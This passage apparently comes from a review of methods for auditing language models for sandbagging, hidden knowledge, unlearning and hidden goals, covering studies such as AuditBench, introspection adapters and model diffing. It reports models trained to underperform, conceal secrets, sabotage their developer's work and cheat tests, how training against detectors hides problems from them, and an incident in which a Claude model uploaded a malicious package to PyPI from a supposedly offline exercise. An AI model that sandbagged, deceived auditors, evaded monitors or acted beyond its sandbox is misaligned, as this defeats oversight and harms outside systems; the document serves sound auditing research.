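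The method is therefore more useful for testing a claim that a model cannot do a task than a claim that it was not sandbagging. The auditor can use the score after training to test the first claim without knowing why the earlier score was lower, but has to explain the improvement to test the second. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training in the short term to remove possible sandbagging, rather than to detect it. The training requires the model's weights but no reading of activations, so a suite made up only of interpretability tools would leave out the most effective method in the game.

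The auditor also has to train on the right task. Training on other tasks improved the broad sandbagger but did not raise the narrow one's hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not restore either model's abilities. For a dangerous task, the auditor would need a correct demonstration, which may be hard to obtain and risky to create. Open-ended work such as research may have no agreed correct answer to demonstrate.

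Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. Only four of the ten models, which include the five from the trial game, were sandbaggers. Even if the team had caught all four, the result would have shown with 95% confidence only that sensitivity was at least 47%. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same base model, and every task had answers that a computer could check.

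Real sandbaggers could be easier or harder to catch than the red team's models, which were trained directly to underperform and so did not have to reason about when to fail. A model that had to work this out might reveal it in its chain of thought. It might also perform well during training to avoid being changed, then continue to sandbag elsewhere. Taylor and Bloom say their sandbaggers probably did not think of themselves as sandbagging, which may have made them harder for some methods to detect. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) finds that research has still focused on behaviour and on recovering abilities, rather than on how sandbagging changes a model's internal representations.

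### White-box and black-box ways to extract a secret

The blue team had to decide whether a model was hiding an ability, but an auditor may also need to find out what a model knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they had it. The first gave hints about a word it never said, the second followed a coded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction meant, and the third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender.

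A smaller language model acted as the auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it one exchange with the audited model, along with the output of one tool. It then had one guess if the secret was the word or the gender, and five if it was the coded instruction.

On ordinary questions, the logit lens and SAEs improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. As a control, the researchers applied the same tools to the original models, which had not learned the secrets. This did not improve the guesses and sometimes misled the auditor. The exception was the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. Lists of tokens helped more than descriptions of SAE features, which were often too broad to identify a particular secret.

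When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the models usually refused, and black-box methods worked best. The most effective was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. The white-box tools also improved on guessing from the reply alone, but by less. Almost nothing worked for the secret word.

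The researchers had expected white-box tools to work because a model must represent a secret internally to use it. But a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case the activations may contain no sign of it. An auditor using a suite to test for dangerous knowledge should therefore record activations while the model works on tasks that require the knowledge, not while it declines to discuss it.

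White-box results can also look better than they should. In an earlier draft of the paper, the tools were much more successful with the secret word because the training data was so narrow that it left traces of the secret throughout the model's activations. When the researchers mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation, most of the advantage disappeared.

The experiment has two limits. A persistent auditor might have uncovered these secrets through ordinary conversation. And while a single token can reveal a word or a gender, instructions for a weapon involve many facts that have to fit together.

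### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model with unlearning, which is further training meant to erase specific knowledge and leave the rest intact. The usual evidence of success is that the model no longer gives the right answers. Testers can show that this evidence is misleading without looking inside the model. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used an automated search for better prompts to recover supposedly forgotten knowledge. Their success rate reached 60% on a benchmark about invented authors and 93% on one about hazardous knowledge.

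Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a mathematical explanation of how a model can keep knowledge that never appears in its answers. Write the model's last step as V = WR + b, where R is the final activations and V the token scores, which the model then converts into probabilities. Suppose the forgotten answer is still encoded along a direction v, and W turns v into the same number λ for every token. Moving the activations by c along v then adds cλ to every score, which cancels out:

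exp(Vᵢ + cλ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ + cλ) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

The output probabilities are the same wherever the activations lie along v, but someone who reads R can still recover the answer. The paper also covers directions that are almost invisible in this way. Under its assumptions, the information that the output Z gives about the forgotten content S, in a context C, has an upper limit:

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

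Here ε measures how much v affects the relative scores of the tokens, and μ_S is the average position of the activations along v for a given S. Reducing ε to zero removes the information from the output but doesn't change the paper's lower limit on the information in R, which does not depend on ε.

This proves only that knowledge could stay hidden in a model in this way. To test whether unlearned models do retain it, the researchers trained a small decoder for each layer on some of the questions and answers the models were meant to forget, then tested it on the rest. On one question whose correct answer was the year 2005, three versions of Llama 2 7B, each unlearned by a different method, answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. A decoder reading a layer near the end recovered 2005 from all three. The researchers found substantial recoverable knowledge on three benchmarks, including the one about hazardous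 knowledge.

Simple linear probes, tested on multiple-choice questions, had suggested that one unlearning method worked well, but decoders that could write out an answer recovered much more knowledge from the same kind of model. A suite with only linear probes would have missed that knowledge. A more powerful decoder may instead overstate what the model knows, because it may learn enough from its own training to guess some answers. To rule this out, an auditor could run the same procedure on a model that never saw the material.

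A fixed suite also needs a score that means the same thing from one model to the next. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) notes that earlier white-box studies had found leftover knowledge but provided no standard score that applies across different sets of forgotten facts. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, propose one called J-Access. They ask a model about invented authors it is supposed to have forgotten and keep only the questions where it does not produce the answer. They then use a refined logit lens, which estimates how later layers would transform the activations from a middle layer. If a word linked to the forgotten author appears among the top 10 tokens, the knowledge counts as accessible. The score compares three models:

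J = (A_unlearned − A_never) / (A_original − A_never)

where A is the share of questions on which the knowledge is accessible, and "never" refers to a model that never saw the material. If the shares were 60% for the original model, 10% for the never-trained one and 45% for the unlearned one, J would be 0.7. A score of 0 means that the unlearned model looks the same as one that never learned the facts.

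Song and colleagues applied this test to 398 public models unlearned by eight methods. In 85% of them, the knowledge was more accessible than in the never-trained model, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant. The median score was 0.69 overall, 1.00 for one of the methods that train a model to say it does not know, and 0.00 for a method called NPO. However, one of the three models from which Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered the year 2005 was also unlearned with NPO. The two results do not contradict each other, because the benchmarks were different, but an auditor should not assume that a model that passes one tool's test would pass another's.

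Leftover traces might not matter if nobody could make the model use them, so Song and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on facts about some of the forgotten authors and checked whether knowledge of the others returned. Models with higher J-Access scores recovered faster and more fully. But the score could not predict which facts would return, so an auditor could use it to warn that a model's unlearning is shallow, but not to certify that a particular dangerous fact is gone. Facts about a few invented authors may be easier to isolate than dangerous knowledge, which overlaps with much of ordinary biology, chemistry and computing.

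The score stopped being useful when the researchers trained models to lower it. It fell, but more of the knowledge returned after fine-tuning, so the training had hidden the knowledge from the test. Reisizadeh and colleagues had more success when they trained a model against decoders that read several layers and adapted as the model changed. After retraining on the news benchmark, their model recalled 61% less text verbatim than one unlearned by a method designed to resist retraining. Its recall of facts was only 19% lower, and for dangerous knowledge the facts matter more than the wording. Before relying on a clean result, an auditor would need to ask whether the developer used the same test during unlearning. If so, the auditor could fine-tune a copy of the model on related material and check what knowledge returned.

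## Testing claims about hidden goals

An auditor testing for dangerous knowledge can start from a list of dangerous subjects. No such list exists for hidden goals, so the auditor has to guess the goal before testing for it. Researchers have planted goals in models to measure how often people and AI agents guess correctly. Interpretability tools helped in some of these experiments, but on the largest set of test models they did worse than inventive prompting.

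### From human teams to agents

In 2025 Anthropic gave four research teams a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned 52 invented facts about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, whatever the dish. The model acted on these supposed preferences and concealed its reason. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed the teams one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause. Three teams found the objective. The fourth did not. It had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, so the experiment does not show how much each kind of access helps.

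Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and tried several tools on it. Two black-box methods had sometimes revealed something about the reward models when used on the original. Having the model write the user's next message worked in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a third-person account of the assistant's odd behaviour worked in 11.4%. Both rates fell to almost zero on the replica.

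An SAE was more promising. One of its features was active both where the replica exploited a bias, for example by adding an unnecessary decimal place or recommending a film, and on the training documents that described the biases. An auditor might still have overlooked this feature, because in the original Llama it responds mainly to technical and scientific text. An outside auditor may also lack the prompts the researchers used to find it, which came from the replica's training data. The researchers did not run an auditing game and say they do not know whether the feature would have helped a team.

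In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that played the original game in place of the human teams, using chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. In one example, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model.

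A single agent won 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer loop pooled their findings, they won 42% of the time. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to winning. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so the rates could be lower on a new model.

### The AuditBench experiment

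*AuditBench* covers many more cases. Its 56 models cover every combination of fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting a behaviour, and two ways of training a model to conceal it. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that display it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4, a fictional model that all the test models play.

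For the basic concealment training, Sheshadri and colleagues used hostile questioning to get confessions from a model playing the same part. They then edited out anything revealing and trained the test models on the edited versions. The stronger method also penalises the original confessions. According to their March 2026 summary, before any concealment training, models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models that had learned from conversations confessed on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

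The investigator agent could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. Five of these tools were white-box: an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle, and two steering vectors, one towards honesty and one towards confession. The rest were black-box, and three of those came in two versions, plain and "scaffolded". In the scaffolded version, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them all on the target and returned the answers. The agent made 16 attempts on each model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

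| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tool is text completion, which gives the model raw text with no chat format and has the model continue it. A model that has learned its behaviour from documents tends to produce more text like those documents. On such models, the scaffolded version of the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after basic concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger kind. Each of the four groups has fourteen models, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the models that had learned from conversations.

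The white-box tools also depended on how the researchers had trained the models.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Concealment training | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Basic | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Basic | Almost none, with success at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 points |

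Steering towards honesty lowered success by about 13 points overall, which accounts for much of the loss in the last two rows. If its effect was similar on every type of model, the other four tools lowered success by only about one point on the models with stronger concealment training. On the easiest models, those four averaged about 51%, well below the best black-box tool. The activation oracle and steering towards confession were the most useful of the five, and the SAE and the logit lens added little on any type of model.

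The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with basic concealment training. This may partly explain why the white-box tools did better on such models.

Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model that acquired a goal in ordinary training, so an auditor cannot tell which rate applies to the model under audit.

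The rates also don't measure how often a finding of no hidden goal would be wrong, because the agent always submits ten guesses and never reports that a model has none. An auditor given this list would still have to find out which guess, if any, was correct, and for a model with no hidden goal, all ten would be wrong.

### Two planted biases

One of the fourteen behaviours is a bias against AI regulation that appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On the easiest version of this model, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, where it used features on AI governance to decide which subject to raise. This is the clearest success for the SAE, a white-box tool that had added little elsewhere. But on the same model the agent succeeded 14 times with the activation oracle, and 15 times each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded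 text completion. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one.

None of the white-box tools helped the agent find another bias, which favors Anthropic's researchers. A model with this bias gives them nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. Ordinary chat seldom exposed it, because the agent had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. Scaffolded sampling of user messages makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, and it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies. With this tool, it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on a model that had learned it from documents and in 14 of 16 on one that had learned it from conversations, both with basic concealment training.

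The white-box tools probably failed because of the prompts. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracle all read activations from the same 50 generic questions. If none suggested that the user worked at Anthropic, the bias may have barely affected those activations. The builders of a push-button suite could add questions from Anthropic staff, but they would have to think of this bias first.

### The tool-to-agent gap

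Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator agent. They gave the tool's output to a language model and asked whether it contained good evidence of the planted behaviour, or enough information to name that behaviour. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. On behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed, an agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Agents also used prefilling badly, often starting the model's reply with words it would probably have produced anyway.

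Noisy output can also lead an agent away from methods that would have worked. The agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, but in only 37 with summaries of conversations from Petri, the automated auditor. Agents with the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped with a model that defers to users who are wrong, raising success from 17 to 41 runs in 64. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the agent followed up false confessions.

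Finally, an agent can have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour is cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. The SAE showed a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

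An automated suite would solve the first of these problems because it runs every test every time, but whoever reads the results would still have to solve the other two.

Automated summaries can leave out evidence that the tests found. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a blind auditing game with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work but had not been trained to hide it, and the other two were sound. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to judge the models.

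The researcher classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, one of which had written in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The overall report left these findings out, and the average scores didn't distinguish the two saboteurs from the sound models, which also misbehaved fairly often. Treutlein and colleagues say the averages would have been enough if the sound models had behaved as well as the released version of Sonnet 4.5. The game used behavioural tests rather than interpretability tools, but an interpretability suite that reported only average probe scores could lose evidence in the same way.

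### Would a stronger investigator do better?

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent might use the same tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between plain and scaffolded tools to narrow as agents improve. Scaffolding raised success with text completion by more than 20 points without giving the agent any new kind of access, which supports this view.

However, stronger investigators have not always benefited from white-box tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. They turned thousands of such experiments into a prediction task, in which a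 strong model reads a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimates the chance that the edit would change the behaviour.

The predictor could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in free text). None of the three tools improved on reading the conversation alone, whether the predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The result was the same after Claude Fable 5 optimised the prompts and settings for each tool overnight.

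The tools affected the predictions, but their helpful output was offset by output that misled the predictor or left out what mattered. The output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden goal, and the predictor could only read activations, not change them. A strong model may also have needed less help, because it could work out many causes from the text. So the result doesn't show how well Opus 4.8 would do on the *AuditBench* models, but it counts against the idea that a better investigator is all these tools need.

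### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same kinds of tools had worked in auditing games. Brief training on one subject can leave that subject active in a model even when the conversation has nothing to do with it, so an auditor can look for concepts in the activations that do not appear in the prompt. In the models they studied, the cause of the behaviour was already in the prompt, so there was no such unexpected concept to find.

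In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects its detection. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in detection would then reflect how a model had learned its quirk rather than how often it showed the quirk.

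On average, an activation oracle led to the right quirk in 41.1% of attempts on models trained directly, but in only 16.3% on "students", which had learned the quirk by imitating the answers of another model that had it. The rate was 10.8% when the quirk was mixed into the data for a normal stage of the model's training, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise at an AI company. If real hidden goals arise in a similar way, the success rates of white-box tools on *AuditBench* are probably higher than they would be on those goals.

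Other evidence suggests the opposite. *How to train your model organism* reports tests on 19 models with the same three quirks. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general abilities, as measured by a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Crude training can damage a model in ways that make a planted behaviour harder for some tools to reveal. Such damage may be limited in *AuditBench*, where three models that the researchers checked kept about 95% of the original's ability to follow instructions.

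When Szablewski and colleagues made the training data more varied by mixing in equal amounts of unrelated text, the oracle did worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four. An auditor therefore cannot correct a published detection rate by simply lowering it to account for the behaviour having been planted. The quirks in this study were harmless and the models had only about a billion parameters, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a dangerous goal in a leading model.

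All the main *AuditBench* results also come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Szablewski and colleagues repeated their experiments on a second base model and found that the easiest and hardest training methods sometimes changed places. If a tool passes on Llama, an auditor would need to test it again on the model under audit.

Planting a hidden behaviour may also work less well on another base model. *AuditBench* includes versions built on Alibaba's Qwen3 14B with the same training data. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of them before using them to test a new auditing method. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and did so clearly more often than the original Qwen.

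The new method worked on all seven. An unbroken run of seven successes supports a claim of only about 65% sensitivity, and only for behaviours that are easy to provoke. Leaving out the other six models makes sense if they never properly learned their behaviour. But a real model might show a dangerous goal as rarely as those six showed theirs, and an auditor would still need to find it.

### Training models to report their own behaviour

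Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, take a different approach to the same benchmark. They gave about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each copy describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can add the same adapter to a new model built on Llama and ask it the same questions. The method requires access to the model's weights but does not read its activations.

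With the adapter, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The last two figures differ from those in the latest version of *AuditBench*, for which Sheshadri and colleagues corrected a fault in the training data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The fault had caused some models to write the user's replies as well as their own. The adapter's 59% and the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion may therefore come from different models, so the one-point difference means little.

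The adapter got 50 of the 56 models to describe their behaviour correctly at least once, but an auditor would also have to recognise the false descriptions. For the two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute's game, 33.0% of answers mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that were not sandbagging. An auditor could use that difference to decide which model to examine first, but a single such answer would be weak evidence.

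With the adapter, answers from the replica of Anthropic's 2025 model revealed 16 of its 52 biases, up from two without the adapter. None revealed the objective the human teams had to find, which was to get high scores from reward models. An auditor would still have needed to work out what connected the biases.

The adapter also works less well on behaviour that a model had before the adapter's training began. In a test of two *AuditBench* behaviours, the models described them in 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers planted them after training the adapter. The rates were 8% and 10% when the model that the researchers copied to make all the training models already had the behaviours. This is a drawback for auditing a company's main model, because any hidden goal would be in every training copy.

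### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Model diffing narrows the search by looking for what has changed between two versions of a model. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two versions give to every possible next token. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

Δ(v, x) = ℓ_new(v, x) − ℓ_old(v, x)

where ℓ is the score before the model converts it into a probability. The researchers suggest using the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position, the software lists the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most. It then counts how often each token appears across the 30,000 lists. A model that has learned a great deal about cakes may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in a text about football. The rise may be far too small to affect what the model writes, but it adds up over thousands of positions.

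On the replica of the 2025 model, a single pass found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "Chocolate" ranked near the top, as did "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the biases. Several of the highest-ranked tokens were forms of "AI", which hinted at the common theme. The results varied with the text used. Spanish and multilingual texts produced words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and maths problems pointed to a bias about stating probabilities as odds.

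Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw only "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" would know which subjects to raise but might not guess the objective. To test whether the tokens help someone without the answers, the researchers gave the tokens to an agent that had to identify what a model's extra training was about. The agent did better with the tokens than without them. It also did better with them than with an older diffing method that compares activations, including when the researchers had diluted the extra training with unrelated text. Here, too, a method that needs only a model's outputs beat one that uses its internals. However, the auditor would need scores for the whole vocabulary, which a company may not provide.

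Szablewski and colleagues found that two activation-based tools, the activation oracle and the logit lens, also generally did better when given the difference between two models' activations than when reading one model alone. The low rates they report for students and for more realistic training come from this easier setting. They warn that many leading models have no natural reference model, and that tools often do poorly without one.

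A company could give an auditor an earlier version of its own model for comparison, but the choice of version matters. The new model would differ in thousands of harmless ways from a version that had not yet learned to act as an assistant, and the auditor would have to find a hidden goal among them. Even the short training in *AuditBench* had side effects. *AuditBench* compared three of its models with the original Llama and found unintended changes, including invented facts and off-topic digressions. A comparison with the previous release would show fewer differences, but it might miss a goal that both releases shared.

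## From tool output to audit finding

A list of words that a new model favours more than its predecessor did, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", may be accurate, but an auditor cannot report it as a finding about the model's goals. Someone first has to work out what the words have in common, propose an explanation and test it.

### Labels, hypotheses and checks

Interpretability tools often give the auditor a label, such as "keeping a secret" for an SAE feature. The auditor can turn this description of the activations into a hypothesis about the model that further evidence could disprove, for example that the model hides a goal from its users. The auditor can then test the hypothesis causally, by changing the activations or the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted, or behaviourally, by putting the model in a situation where the hypothesis predicts something unusual.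 The conclusion should claim no more than the test supports.

Anthropic followed all these steps in September 2026, when it assessed the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. In the worst of them, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model generally called the internet a simulation.

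In July, Anthropic took this reasoning at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

For the new assessment, Anthropic used two interpretability tools to label the model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder described the activations in paragraphs, and a tool called the T-lens measured how closely an activation resembled the average activation just before a given word in ordinary text. Because the autoencoder's descriptions can include made-up content and the T-lens scores only single words, Anthropic looked for concepts that both tools indicated. The results weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

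The stronger evidence came from editing the transcript and running the model again. Shortly before the point where the model committed to the upload, the researchers added signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model the outputs from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The model abandoned its original route to the upload only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

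Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It did not conclude that the model had knowingly lied, because it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

A push-button suite could have produced the labels and run a standard causal check, such as suppressing a feature and recording whether the answers changed. But the most informative edits depended on someone reading this transcript and asking what the model would do if it took the warning signs seriously. Without that work, a suite gets no further than labels or hypotheses that a language model drafts from them. An investigator agent can go further, but agents sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence, which is one cause of the tool-to-agent gap in *AuditBench*.

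Barez and colleagues, who also leave the interpretation of findings to people, treat causal verification as a separate task from extracting features. They cite calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable. By that standard, an automated explanation remains a hypothesis until someone has run a test it could have failed. A match between a feature's description and its activity on new text validates the description, but not a claim about the model's goals. In their reports, auditors could mark each statement as a label, an untested hypothesis or a claim that survived a named check.

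### Evidence from the wrong case

If a language model drafts the audit report, it also has to judge which of the suite's outputs are relevant. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested how well a model does this. A small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policy documents. Each report had to identify the issues in a passage, such as who must do what, and cite evidence. The model wrote ten reports on each passage, 600 in total, and only the evidence it was given changed between the ten.

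The internal evidence came from running interpretability tools on another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. A full package contained SAE features with their labels, tokens from the logit lens, the effects of steering, and short descriptions that stood in for an activation oracle's answers. The report writer's prompt included instructions to treat these entries as hypotheses or pointers, and to cite one only if it directly supported a finding.

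As a control, Yoo gave the report writer a package from a different case without telling it. Reports written from the wrong package cited an average of 9.65 pieces of evidence, 95% of the 10.13 cited with the right one. Citation rates were especially high for readable SAE labels, at 93.2% of those available in the right package and 95.9% of those in the wrong one.

Reviewers then scored the reports from four of the ten conditions, using briefs they had prepared from the passages before seeing any reports. The table shows the average scores on a scale of 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

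| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and notes from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Of the 60 control reports, 39 were largely right about the passage but badly misused the internal evidence, scoring at least 4 on both measures. Only 3 of those 39 warned about weak evidence. In one case, the passage came from Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and covered confidentiality and complaints. The control report was partly right about confidentiality but cited internal evidence about transparency that belonged to another case. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion was plausible could have missed the error.

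All 60 control reports scored 5 for misuse, so the figure of 39 is the number that also scored at least 4 for correctness. The other 21 scored below 4 for correctness, while no report in the other three conditions did. The irrelevant evidence therefore seems to have done some harm.

Without the extracts, even the right internal evidence did not improve the reports. Their correctness hardly changed, but they relied less on the wording of the passage. Supplying both kinds of evidence gave the most useful reports. The experiment does not show why, because the combined package had about 23 items and the extracts alone had only about three.

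Yoo also ran a causal check to find out whether the target model's activations carried the kind of information that the reports read into them. The method, called patching, uses two versions of a question with different correct answers. The researcher copies activations from the model's run on the first version into its run on the second, then measures how far the first answer returns:

R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

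Here m is the model's preference for the first answer over the alternative. An R of 0 means that the copied activations had no effect, and 1 means that they restored the preference completely. For questions about whether a rule was binding, R was about 0.20 at layer 7 and 0.14 at layer 8, both above the threshold of 0.09 that Yoo had set using randomly chosen positions. For questions about who held authority, no layer passed. The effect on questions about binding rules disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt. The reports repeatedly cited broad labels such as "transparency" and "accountability", which can describe the subject of a text without identifying anything that drives the model's answer.

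The experiment is a limited guide to AI audits. Both models were small, and a stronger report writer might have noticed that the evidence did not fit. Yoo did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. The reports also interpreted policy passages rather than properties of a model. The report writer could find the right answer in the passage, but an auditor looking for a hidden goal has no text to check. That could make irrelevant evidence more harmful in a model audit, or make the auditor more careful with it. In the 20 cases Yoo used to compare reviewers, they agreed closely about misuse but much less about correctness, so the exact figure of 39 is uncertain.

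Audit standards require relevant evidence, and an auditor could use Yoo's control to test for relevance. The auditor would give the report writer a suite's results from a different model and check whether the writer reached the same conclusion with the same confidence. If so, the suite's output was not supporting the conclusion.

### Whether evidence has to end in behaviour

An auditor may have good evidence of misalignment from a model's internals and still fail to persuade anyone. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that people will take strong and expensive action, such as withdrawing a model, only if the evidence ultimately rests on behaviour they can understand.

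The essay describes a hypothetical tool, trained to answer honestly, that predicts an action would have terrible consequences that are unlikely to be accidental. People cannot see how the action would cause those consequences, even after an explanation. The essay argues that this prediction would probably not trigger a strong response, even if the tool had excellent theoretical and experimental support. It applies the same reasoning to a deception probe that gives a stronger signal when researchers give a model a fake chance to escape.

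The claim is about persuasion, so a tool could be right and still not change anyone's mind. The claim still allows several uses for internals. A tool could lead researchers to a prompt on which the model does something plainly bad, as the SAE did for the bias against AI regulation in *AuditBench*. The researchers would have to show that they had not searched too hard, because enough searching might make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence could also support one reading of an ambiguous act. If a model sabotaged a piece of research, its activations might help show whether it meant to. The essay predicts that such evidence will play a minor or moderate part in the case against a model.

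Companies could also commit in advance to act on a tool's result. The essay suggests a binding contract, in effect a bet between people who worry more about misalignment and people who worry less. This would remove much of the need to persuade anyone after an alarm, but the parties would first have to agree on how often the tool raises false alarms.

One reader replied that interpretability researchers should take the essay as a challenge to explain their results better, so that decision-makers understand why a suspicious probe score is alarming. Another questioned the essay's suggestion that developers could use a robust enough detector to improve their training methods. Optimising a model against a detector may only hide the problem from the detector, much as Song and colleagues found when they trained models to lower an unlearning score.

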